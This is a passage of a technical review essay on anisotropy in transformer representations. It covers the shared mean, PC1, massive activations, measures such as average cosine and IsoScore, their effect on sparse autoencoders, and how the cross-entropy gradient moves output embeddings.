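# Are the dominant non-semantic directions in transformer representations caused by the training objective or by anisotropy?

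## What is a dominant direction, and when does it count as non-semantic?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It represents each word or word fragment of its input as a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. In practice, a handful of directions account for most of the arrows' length or variation, whereas arrows that used the space evenly would point in all directions. These dominant directions often have little to do with what the text means, so even unrelated words such as "glacier" and "invoice" can have vectors that point almost the same way.

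Researchers have offered two explanations for the dominant directions. One is that the training objective causes them, because language models learn by predicting words and some words are much more common than others. The other is that they are part of anisotropy, a general tendency of transformer vectors to crowd into a narrow cone. Whether these explanations conflict depends on what "anisotropy" means as a cause and which dominant direction is in question.

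### From tokens to predictions

Designs differ in detail, but the Llama family of open models, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, take as their reference, is typical. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table holds one learned vector for each vocabulary entry, and the model looks up the vector for each token of the input. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which works on every position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output $F$ to what was there:

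$$h \leftarrow h + F(\mathrm{norm}(h))$$

The hidden state is the vector at one position after a given layer, and the residual stream is the running sum that carries it from layer to layer. Because the stream is a sum, whatever one block adds stays there until a later block cancels it.

The "norm" in the formula is normalisation. Llama models use RMSNorm, which rescales the vector to a fixed length ($\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ coordinates) without changing its direction, apart from a learned scale that the next weight matrix can absorb. A block therefore responds only to the direction of the hidden state, and a very large component along one direction shrinks everything else in the block's input. GPT-2 and BERT, two older models studied in much of this literature, use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the vector's own coordinates and adds a learned bias vector that is the same for every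 token. Because the average is taken within each vector, subtracting it does not in general remove an offset common to all tokens.

At the top, the model normalises the last hidden state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one vector $u_w$ for each vocabulary token $w$. The dot product $z_w = u_w \cdot h$ is that token's logit, its raw score. The softmax turns logits into probabilities,

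$$p_w = \frac{\exp(z_w)}{\sum_v \exp(z_v)},$$

and the training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p$ for the token that really came next. BERT has a different task, filling in masked tokens from the context on both sides, but the same kind of loss. In both GPT-2 and BERT a single matrix serves as embedding table and unembedding, as the formulas of Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, make plain. Whatever the loss does to the output vectors then happens to the input vectors too.

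### Anisotropy, the shared mean and PC1

Two vectors have a cosine similarity of 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) follows Kawin Ethayarajh (2019) in defining anisotropy as the expected cosine similarity of randomly sampled token vectors in a given layer. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosines of random directions have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.016, so even an average of 0.2 is not due to chance. Current models can have much higher averages. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports averages from 0.86 to 0.99 at the layers it examined in 21 models.

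A little algebra shows where such numbers come from. Let $m$ be the shared mean, the average of all the hidden states in a layer, and let $s^2$ be the average squared distance of a hidden state from $m$. Take two hidden states from unrelated contexts and write them as $h = m + e$ and $h' = m + e'$. Their dot product is

$$h \cdot h' = |m|^2 + m \cdot e + m \cdot e' + e \cdot e'.$$

The deviations $e$ and $e'$ average to zero and are independent of each other, so the last three terms vanish on average and leave $|m|^2$. The same expansion gives $|m|^2 + s^2$ for the average squared length of a hidden state. If most hidden states have about the same length, one can divide the one average by the other:

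$$\text{average cosine} \approx \frac{|m|^2}{|m|^2 + s^2}.$$

With $|m| = 3$ and $s = 1$, the average cosine is $9/(9+1) = 0.9$, so a mean three times as long as the typical deviation makes unrelated tokens look nearly identical. An average cosine of 0.5 implies that the mean and the typical deviation are equally long, and 0.99 implies that the mean is about ten times as long. For vectors of length exactly 1, the denominator is 1 and the average cosine is $|m|^2$. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) tested five embedding models whose mean vectors had lengths from 0.19 to 0.85, which correspond to average cosines from 0.04 to 0.72.

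Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive a more general version for averages over many tokens. Averaging $n$ hidden states divides $s^2$ by $n$ and leaves $m$ unchanged, so the cosine rises with $n$ regardless of the text's content. They checked this on random vectors instead of hidden states, using 4,096 coordinates with unit-variance noise in each and a mean vector of length 10. The formula gives an expected cosine of about 0.02 between single vectors of this kind and about 0.7 between averages of 100 of them.

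*A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (Wang, 2026) also lets us check the formula on a trained network, a small recurrent language model whose working state is one vector. The mean of that state has length 107 and a typical state has length 132, so the formula predicts a cosine of $(107/132)^2 \approx 0.66$. The cosine between states far apart in the same text levels off near 0.65. This model is not a transformer, but the algebra doesn't depend on the architecture.

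The approximation fails when a few hidden states are far longer than the rest, which happens in transformers. Suppose 99 of every 100 hidden states follow the worked example, and the hundredth has length 1,000 in a perpendicular direction. Nearly all random pairs still have a cosine around 0.9, and the true average is about 0.88. But the long states dominate both $m$ and $s$, so the formula gives about 0.01.

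The same example shows why the mean needs a separate name from the first principal component (PC1), which is the direction of greatest variance after subtracting the mean. Here PC1 points almost directly at the giant token and accounts for more than 99.9% of the variance, although 99% of the tokens have almost no component along it. Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, is somewhat similar. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a correlation above 0.999 between a token's PC1 coefficient and the length of its hidden state.

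Some analyses don't subtract the mean, and then the leading direction is often just the mean. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured a cosine near 0.99 between the mean and the top singular vector of the uncentred data in Qwen3-0.6B. "The top direction" of the same layer can therefore refer to different vectors in two papers.

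### Four things that go by one name

At least four objects appear in the literature as dominant directions.

Every token's vector contains the shared mean with roughly the same coefficient. Cao and colleagues found that individual tokens' cosines with the mean were almost all positive, while their cosines with the next singular direction were positive for some tokens and negative for others.

A massive-activation direction appears at very few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call a coordinate of a hidden state massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. In LLaMA2-7B, such values occur in only two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Sun, Canziani and colleagues add that the affected coordinates spike together, in almost fixed proportions, and only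 in intermediate layers. Because the proportions barely change, these large values define a direction. The same tokens are often attention sinks, which receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning, but a sink is a pattern in the attention weights rather than a direction in the hidden states.

Outlier dimensions are single coordinates with extreme values for most inputs. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, fed 50,000 text fragments to eight models. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median value fell in the top 1% of all absolute values in the last layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers among several thousand coordinates. Most were not outliers in earlier layers, and a standard criterion for massive activations found none in the last layer, so outlier dimensions overlap only slightly with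 massive activations.

Frequency and position directions get their name from the quantity that their coefficients follow. In GPT-2 small, Kobayashi and colleagues took the bias vector of the final LayerNorm and computed its dot product with each word's output embedding. The result rises with the word's frequency in the training text, with a rank correlation of 0.78. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) describes something similar, a common direction of the output embeddings along which the logarithm of a token's average output probability varies linearly. For position, *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits the hidden state of text $c$ at position $t$ into four parts:

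$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the shared mean. The position part is the average over all texts at position $t$, minus $\mu$. The context part is the average over all positions in text $c$, minus $\mu$. The residual is what remains. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) uses a coarser split into a positional vector and a semantic vector, then divides the positional vector into a mean and a per-position offset.

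A direction can belong to more than one of these kinds. When the mean state of Wang's model is passed through the unembedding, the top tokens are common ones such as the comma, "and" and "the", so the mean is partly a frequency direction. When Kobayashi and colleagues removed the frequency direction from the output embeddings of BERT base, the average cosine between the embeddings fell from 0.15 to 0.09, so that direction accounts for only part of the anisotropy.

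The choice of vectors also matters. In the same BERT model, the output embeddings are partly aligned with the frequency direction, but the hidden states just before the bias is added are almost perpendicular to it, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08. An explanation of one may therefore not apply to the other.

### Tests for "non-semantic"

Nobody has an agreed measure of meaning, so the label has to rest on indirect tests.

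The cleanest test is to replace the direction's coefficient with a constant, its average over many texts, and see whether the model's predictions get worse. Sun, Chen and colleagues did this with the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts real text, stayed at 5.47 on the WikiText corpus. If fixing a value doesn't make predictions worse, later layers were not getting information about the particular text from it.

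The coefficients of many dominant directions do vary, and for those we can measure how well surface facts predict the coefficient, such as the token's frequency, its position, or whether it is punctuation. The relationship is often less clear-cut than the label "non-semantic" suggests. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in Pythia-1.4B, the size of the PC1 coefficient has a rank correlation of about 0.55 with token frequency at positions after the first. Squaring that gives about 0.3, so token frequency leaves most of the variation in rank unexplained. At the first position the correlation is about −0.62, and a figure pooled across positions would hide this reversal.

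A stricter version of the test keeps the token and its position fixed, changes the meaning, and checks whether the coefficient changes. For example, "bank" could appear at the same position in a text about a river and in one about a mortgage. The four-part split offers a way to run this test in bulk, since variation along a position direction should appear in $\mathrm{pos}_t$, and variation that follows the content should appear in $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ and the residual.

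Finally, one can delete the direction and run tasks that depend on meaning. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) recounts that Jiaqi Mu and Pramod Viswanath improved performance on downstream tasks in 2018 by subtracting the mean from pre-transformer word embeddings and removing the top few principal components. If a semantic task goes better without a direction, the direction was mostly interfering with that task.

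None of these tests is decisive by itself. A word's frequency is related to its grammatical role ("of" is common because of its role in sentences), and grammar is related to meaning. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that much of the dominant geometry reflects syntax. It seems safest to treat "non-semantic" as a matter of degree and to say which test a direction passed.

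A non-semantic direction can still have a function. Besides setting the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to their average, Sun, Chen and colleagues also set them to zero. Perplexity went to infinity, and mean accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. The model depends on these activations even though they are the same for every text, much as a regression depends on its intercept. Last-layer outlier dimensions also have a function, since they favour frequent words in most of the models that Macocco and colleagues studied.

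### What each explanation predicts

In the objective account, hidden states share a component because tokens differ in frequency. Without information about the context, a model minimizes cross-entropy by predicting the unigram distribution, which gives each token its share of the training text. Hidden states can supply this default through a constant part $m$, which adds the same amount $u_w \cdot m$ to the logit of token $w$ in every context. This amount must be high for frequent tokens and low for rare ones. A variant of the account emphasizes rare tokens. Because they are almost never the correct token, the loss keeps pushing their vectors away from the hidden states, in much the same direction each time.

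If this is right, the dominant direction should decode to frequent tokens, grow as the model learns the word counts, and shrink if the model can store them elsewhere. Wang tested the last prediction by adding a learnable output bias to a 50-million-parameter version. The bias learned the same frequent words, but the mean shortened by only 6%, from 64.5 to 60.3. Wang suspects that the mean also serves another purpose, perhaps giving the normalisation step a stable length. That is plausible, but this was one run, and a redundant mean might persist because the loss does not penalise it.

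"Caused by anisotropy" is harder to pin down, since people can mean three different things by it.

The claim that anisotropy causes the shared mean may be circular. Anisotropy is a high average cosine, and by the approximation above, the average cosine is high when the mean is long relative to the spread. The claim then amounts to saying that the mean is large because it is large, which no experiment can support or refute. Subtracting the mean must bring the average cosine close to zero by arithmetic, as long as no giant tokens interfere. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) reasoned in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* that if a drift of the mean explains anisotropy, layers with a longer mean should have higher cosines. They found no significant correlation in several models. But the average cosine depends on $|m|$ relative to $s$, and a layer can have both a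 longer mean and a wider spread, so the lack of correlation with $|m|$ alone is not evidence against that explanation.

Anisotropy may also be inherited from the embedding table. If the embedding vectors all lean one way, the lean could survive into every later layer, because the residual stream starts from those vectors and only adds to them. The mean hidden state should then resemble the mean embedding, and re-centring the table should weaken the lean in later layers. Wang's model doesn't show this resemblance, since the ten tokens decoded from the mean embedding include none of the ten decoded from the mean hidden state. Inheritance also doesn't explain why the embeddings lean in the first place. If the cause is cross-entropy training on tokens of unequal frequency, then inheritance is one way the objective produces anisotropy rather than a competing explanation.

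The remaining possibility, and the only real alternative to the objective account, is that the architecture produces anisotropy whatever the objective. Godey and colleagues argue that self-attention is the source. Their argument has two parts, with different predictions. If untrained attention layers already make vectors more alike, the effect should be visible at initialisation. If training of any kind favours sharply focused attention, and sharp attention is easier to get from vectors with a common offset, the effect should appear during training, under many objectives. They acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational.

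| Experiment | Objective account | Inheritance from the embeddings | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure before any training | No dominant direction | None, since random embeddings have almost no mean | Already present, or absent if it needs training to sharpen attention |
| Train on text with equal token frequencies | Direction shrinks | Shrinks only if unequal frequencies had skewed the table | No change |
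| Train on images or sound, with no skewed set of classes to predict | Direction shrinks | Shrinks if the input has no embedding table | No change |
| Keep the embedding table centred throughout training | Little change, since later layers can write the offset themselves | Direction shrinks | Little change |
| Replace attention with another mechanism, same loss and data | No change | No change | Direction shrinks |

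Godey and colleagues test models that read single characters or bytes, reasoning that anisotropy caused by rare or unused vocabulary entries should mostly disappear without those entries. This is a fair test of the rare-token variant of the objective account. A large shared mean in these models is still compatible with the rest of the account, because characters and bytes also have unequal frequencies (a space is far more common than a "q"), so the model still has a default distribution to store.

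## How dominant are these directions, and how far does the answer depend on the measure?

Most of these predictions are that a direction will shrink or stay the same, so testing them requires measuring its size. Researchers use several measures, and on the same hidden states one can be near its maximum while another is near its minimum.

### Average cosine, layer by layer

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) randomly sampled 1,000 word occurrences for each layer of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older recurrent network, and measured the average cosine between their vectors. The sentences came from public textual similarity tasks, which use the same words in many different contexts.

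The average cosine was above zero everywhere except in ELMo's input layer, which builds a word's vector from its characters and ignores context. In GPT-2 it stayed around 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. It also generally rose through the layers of BERT and ELMo, with exceptions such as a sharp drop in BERT's last layer. Because the average was nearly always higher in hidden layers than in the input layer, Ethayarajh suggested that anisotropy is inherent to putting words in context, or at least a by-product of it. ELMo has no self-attention, so self-attention can't be the only source of a high average cosine.

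These averages affect how to interpret any other cosine. Suppose the vectors of "dog" in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If random words average 0.99, the vectors of "dog" are less alike than those of unrelated words, so the 0.95 is not evidence that context hardly matters. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-word average before drawing conclusions about context.

William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel looked inside the average in *All Bark and No Bite*. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate,

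$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{|u|\,|v|},$$

so averaging each term over many pairs shows how much each coordinate contributes. They did this for 500,000 random pairs, drawn from 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia, in four transformers with 768 coordinates each. If all coordinates contributed equally, each would supply 0.13% of the total. The table also includes Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector, here with 300 coordinates.

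| Model and layer | Average cosine | From the largest coordinate | From the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 28% | 81% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% | 8% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% | 30% |

After the five coordinates that contributed most to the average cosine were deleted, no layer of any transformer tested had an average above 0.25. In the extreme case, XLNet's last layer, one coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

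Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy is not a global property of the space. This is true in the model's own coordinates, but rotating all the vectors together could spread the same offset over all 768 coordinates without changing any cosine. A shared mean is always a single direction, so what their result adds is that this direction lies almost along a coordinate axis. A causal account has to explain that alignment as well as the mean's length.

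They also separated two ways in which a coordinate can dominate. A coordinate with a large, nearly constant value pushes every cosine towards 1 but barely affects which pairs are more similar than others. A coordinate that averages zero but varies enormously keeps the average cosine low while determining which pairs look alike. To see which was happening, they recomputed the cosines without the top coordinates and correlated them with the originals. In XLNet's last layer, the cosines recomputed without one coordinate explained only 3% of the variation in the originals. In BERT's layer 11 the figure was 5%. In GPT-2's last layer it was 82% after removing one coordinate but only 23% after removing three.

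These coordinates vary, and much of the variation follows surface features, particularly full stops and the first position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between tokens at the first position is above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

### What each measure responds to

*IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) uses the statistical definition of isotropy, which requires equal variance in every direction and places no condition on the mean. By this definition, average cosine does not measure isotropy. The paper compares average cosine with several alternatives.

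The PC1 share is the fraction of the total variance that lies along the first principal component. The partition-function measure is the smallest value of $Z(c) = \sum_x \exp(c \cdot x)$ divided by the largest, where $x$ ranges over all the vectors and $c$ over all unit vectors. A result near 1 means that no direction stands out. In practice researchers try only the principal axes, since nobody can check every direction.

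IsoScore is their own proposal. They define it in seven steps, which simplify to a short formula. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the variances along the $n$ principal components, then

$$k = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_n^2}, \qquad \text{IsoScore} = \frac{k-1}{n-1}.$$

Here $k$ is the effective number of directions in use. It ranges from 1, when a single direction has all the variance, to $n$, when all the variances are equal, so IsoScore runs from 0 to 1.

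An artificial example shows how differently the four measures behave. It starts with a large sample of 768-dimensional vectors with a mean of zero and a total variance of 100 spread evenly over all directions, so a typical vector has length 10. Changes are then made one at a time.

| Change | Average cosine | PC1 share | Partition measure | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.13% | 1 | 1 |
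| One token in 100 has length 1,000 along a fixed direction | 0 | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Every token gains the same offset, of length 30 | 0.9 | 0.13% | 0 | 1 |
| Every token varies along one direction, with mean 0 and variance 9,900 | 0 | 99% | 0 | 0 |

The variance along the giant token's direction is $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 1{,}000^2 = 9{,}900$. The other 99 tokens contribute $0.99 \times 100 = 99$, so PC1 accounts for $9{,}900/9{,}999$, or 99%, of the variance. The giant token has little effect on the average cosine because it appears in only about 2% of the pairs. Since cosines lie between −1 and 1, it can shift the average by at most 0.04, whatever the other tokens look like.

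A shared offset, by contrast, raises the average cosine to 0.9 but leaves the PC1 share unchanged, because the mean is subtracted before PC1 is computed.

The last row shows that PC1 share and IsoScore give the same result when one token in a hundred is an extreme outlier as when every token varies along one direction. Telling these cases apart requires looking at individual tokens, for instance by dropping those with the longest vectors and measuring again. The partition measure is even less specific, since it collapses in all three cases.

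Rudman and colleagues call the common measures brittle because they fail some of six simple tests on artificial data. For example, a measure should stay the same when the data are rotated and rise steadily as the data use more dimensions. Average cosine passes only the rotation test, the partition measure passes two tests, the share of variance in the leading components passes three, and IsoScore passes all six. In the test most relevant here, they moved the mean of a ten-dimensional cloud without changing its spread, and both average cosine and the partition measure changed. A centred two-dimensional cloud with 75 times as much variance along one axis as the other has an average cosine of zero, the same as a perfectly even cloud.

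This is a good argument against using average cosine to measure spread, but a weaker one for abandoning it altogether. The tests follow from a definition that excludes the mean, and a long shared mean is one of the things that need explaining. IsoScore would be useless for studying that mean. It is also brittle in its own way, as the giant token shows. The IsoScore paper's stability test mixes points from a ball with points from a line, which doesn't cover a rare point a hundred times longer than the others.

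"IsoScore: Measuring the Uniformity of Embedding Space Utilization" reports IsoScores below 0.18 on real text in every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT. With 768 coordinates, that corresponds to fewer than about 140 evenly used directions. The paper's average cosines were also much lower than those published earlier. It attributes the gap to sampling noise, because it used 250,000 pairs and some earlier studies used only 1,000. That seems unlikely, because the standard error of an average over 1,000 independent cosines can't exceed $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$. Differences in the text or the processing are a more plausible cause.

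### PC1 and the first token

Real models have tokens similar to the giant one in the example. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, by Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan, measured PC1 in the middle layer of a range of models. The first column of figures below uses 200,000 tokens of held-out Wikipedia text. The other two columns use a smaller sample, in which they recomputed PC1 after dropping the first position.

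| Model | PC1 share, large sample | Small sample, all positions | Small sample, first position dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | – | – |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 76.5% | 66.7% |
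| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | – | – |

In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, PC1 dominates almost entirely because of one token per text. Among the other tokens, the leading direction holds only 3–4% of the variance.

Qwen and Pythia look different because they have massive activations at later positions too. These are still rare. Tokens with extremely long vectors make up about 2% of the sample in Qwen-2.5-7B and 3% in Pythia-1.4B. In a related model, Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of tokens whose vectors were more than ten times as long as the median, and the PC1 share in layer 7 fell from 99.7% to 2.9%.

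PC1's share of the variance also depends on the tokenizer's settings. Llama's tokenizer normally puts a special marker at the start of every text. Without the marker, PC1 holds 98.2% of the variance, and dropping the first position only lowers this to 91.3%, so the extreme values then occur at other tokens too. In Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, removing the marker lowers PC1's share from 76.5% to 8.8%.

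The PC1 share also depends on passage length, so it is hard to interpret when the length isn't reported. For Pythia-160M, the share was 87.6% with passages of 128 tokens, 66.6% with 512 and 33.0% with 2,049. This is roughly what one would expect if each passage contains a fixed number of giant tokens, since they make up a quarter as much of a passage that is four times as long. The ratio of PC1 variance to all other variance should then fall by a factor of four each time, and it goes from 7.1 to 2.0 to 0.49.

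Giant tokens also distort the mean. In the artificial example, they give the whole sample a mean of length 10, although 99% of the tokens have no offset. In Pythia-1.4B, the absolute cosine between PC1 and the mean is 0.95. A long mean therefore does not show that ordinary tokens share a component, and one has to check their mean separately.

In Pythia-160M, PC1's share of the variance is 5% in the embeddings, passes 59% after the third layer, and stays above 90% through the middle of the network. It is 64% after the last layer but only 6% after the final normalisation, which gives all the vectors similar lengths. Every block normalises its input in the same way, so PC1's share is much higher in the raw residual stream than in the normalised input each block uses.

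Three untrained copies of the same model had PC1 shares of about 5% or less in every layer, so training creates this direction. The PC1 calculation subtracts the mean, so this result doesn't show whether untrained layers have a shared mean. The training doesn't have to involve words. In DINOv2-base, a vision model trained on images without labels, PC1 holds 96% of the variance among image patches. In a version with extra blank tokens, called registers, it holds only 4%.

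Delisle and Tan also tested what PC1 encodes. In eight language models, its coefficient explained at most 1.4% of the variance in log token frequency, while the rest of the hidden state explained more than 91%. This is compatible with the moderate rank correlation in Pythia-1.4B, because ranks give small differences among ordinary tokens as much weight as the gap between ordinary and giant ones. But it means the middle-layer PC1 is not mainly a frequency direction, which counts against the simplest version of the training-objective explanation for this kind of direction.

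They then trained linear classifiers to recognise sentiment, news topics and emotions. Average accuracy was 80.02% with GPT-2's full hidden states, 80.04% without PC1, and 38% with PC1 alone. Guessing would give about 35%.

The models still use the direction. Setting every token's PC1 coefficient to the overall average raised GPT-2's loss from 3.93 to 4.73, and Qwen-2.5-7B's from 2.58 to 8.44. Setting it to the average for the token's position instead barely harmed GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, so in those models the coefficient matters mainly because it marks the first position. Qwen's loss still rose to 4.44; position alone doesn't determine which of its later tokens have very large coefficients.

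### How a dominant direction hides errors

The choice of measure matters in practice for sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers use to break hidden states into understandable parts. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each hidden state from a few of them. Researchers usually judge the reconstruction by the share of variance it explains.

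Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders that could use up to 64 features per token. Let $w$ be the PC1 share and $U$ the fraction of variance left unexplained. The total then splits into two parts:

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}.$$

The autoencoders rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, so the first part is close to zero and the total is about $(1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$. In Qwen-2.5-7B, $1-w$ is only 0.0011. The autoencoder left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, but only 0.04% of the total variance, so the headline score was 99.96%. The corresponding unexplained shares were 14% outside PC1 and 0.4% overall for GPT-2, and 22% and 7% for Gemma-2-9B, where PC1 is less dominant.

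PC1 also distorted the ranking of features. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the language model's loss rose after deleting each one, then looked for matching features in autoencoders trained from other random starting points. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random, although one would expect the most important features to be the easiest to find again.

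The reason is that there are many ways to rebuild a single direction $v$. One feature pointing along $v$ would do. So would a pair of tilted features,

$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u,$$

because the $u$ parts cancel when the two are added. Any $u$ perpendicular to $v$ works, so each training run can settle on a different set. Deleting one member of the set spoils the cancellation and does a lot of damage, which puts these arbitrary features at the top of the ranking.

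Tilted features need larger coefficients than an aligned one, but the autoencoder limits only the number of active features. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on coefficient size in GPT-2, matches among the top 50 rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. This result strongly supports their explanation.

Their main remedy was to subtract the PC1 component, train the autoencoder on what remained, and then add the component back. In the affected models, matches among the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but only by 1–5% in the other models. Replacing Qwen's real hidden states with the reconstruction also damaged its predictions 44% less.

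The new top features were also more useful for changing behaviour. By editing five of them, Delisle and Tan flipped Pythia-1.4B's choice between "is" and "are" in 37.5% of cases, whereas editing the old top features never did. The edits worked much less often in GPT-2 (7%) and Qwen (2%). The remedy did not make autoencoders reproducible in general, since the match rate over the whole dictionary remained between 44% and 68%.

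In GPT-2, ignoring the first position when ranking the features raised the share of matches from 5.5% to 70% without retraining.

### The input embeddings of six recent models

Rohan Shravan's *Kronecker Embeddings* (May 2026) shows a different problem, this one with the shared mean. It compares the input embedding tables of six models by the length of the mean vector and the average cosine.

| Model | Average cosine | Length of the mean |
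|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Shravan describes GPT-OSS-120B as about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model, leaving SmolLM2 aside, and has no firm explanation for it. But GPT-OSS-120B ranks only fourth by average cosine, and the difference is probably due to scale. By the formula that relates average cosine to the mean and the spread, a mean of length 22 and a cosine of 0.05 imply a typical deviation of about 96. The mean is then less than a quarter as long as the typical deviation, so vectors throughout the table are long, unless a few exceptionally long ones distort the figures. Relative to spread, which is the comparison that matters here, SmolLM2 has the unusually large mean, since its implied deviation is 2.4, only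 slightly longer than the mean.

These low cosines also bear on whether hidden states inherit their lean from the embedding table. Five of the six tables have average cosines of 0.13 or less, while other researchers have found values above 0.85 in the hidden states of current models. This comparison is imperfect because the models differ and an average over the vocabulary gives rare words the same weight as common ones. But Timkey and van Schijndel compared layers within the same model, on running text, and found a similar gap. XLNet's average cosine is 0.04 in the embedding layer and 0.98 in layer 11, and BERT's rises from 0.07 to 0.51. GPT-2 starts much higher, at 0.48. In XLNet and BERT, at least, the later layers must produce most of the lean.

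### Which claims survive a change of measure

Anisotropy does not consistently increase with depth. Ethayarajh's average cosines do increase, but in Timkey and van Schijndel's data GPT-2's average falls from 0.63 in layer 1 to 0.46 in layer 8 before rising to 0.89 at the end. Rudman and colleagues found no significant drop in IsoScore from early to late layers, and the PC1 share in Pythia-160M peaks in the middle layers.

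In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, the PC1 share of 97% depends on one token per text, so it doesn't show that most tokens lie near one line. A narrow cone better describes many late layers, where unrelated tokens have high cosine similarity, but the cone's axis involves only a few coordinates, and the rest are much closer to isotropic.

Two narrower claims are well supported. In the middle layers of many trained transformers, a small percentage of tokens have enormous values along one direction, called massive activations. In many layers, ordinary tokens also have clearly positive cosines with one another, which suggests a shared offset. Neither implies the other, so an experiment that removes the tokens with massive activations reveals little about what causes the offset. The appropriate measure of the offset is the average cosine, or the length of the mean relative to the spread, computed without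 the tokens that have the largest norms. The appropriate measure of massive activations is the PC1 share, computed both with and without those tokens.

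## Does predicting tokens of unequal frequency push all embeddings the same way?

The claim that the training objective causes the dominant non-semantic directions is easiest to check at the output layer. The loss acts directly on the unembedding's token vectors there, so one can calculate which way it pushes each vector and whether the pushes add up to a shared offset.

### How one prediction moves every output vector

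Suppose the final hidden state is $h$ and the token that really comes next is $t$. With the softmax written out, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_v \exp(z_v).$$

When the logit of token $i$ rises slightly, the second term rises at the rate $p_i$. The first term falls at the rate 1 if $i$ is the true token and otherwise stays put. Since $z_i = u_i \cdot h$, the gradient for the vector $u_i$ is

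$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = (p_i - \delta_{it})\,h,$$

where $\delta_{it}$ is 1 for the true token and 0 for all others. Gradient descent steps against the gradient, so with learning rate $\eta$ the update is

$$\Delta u_i = \eta\,(\delta_{it} - p_i)\,h.$$

A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the true token's vector toward the hidden state $h$, and moves every other token's vector away from $h$ in proportion to that token's predicted probability. If the model gave the true token a probability of 0.6 and a wrong token 0.01, the true token's vector moves by $+0.4\,\eta h$ and the wrong token's by $-0.01\,\eta h$.

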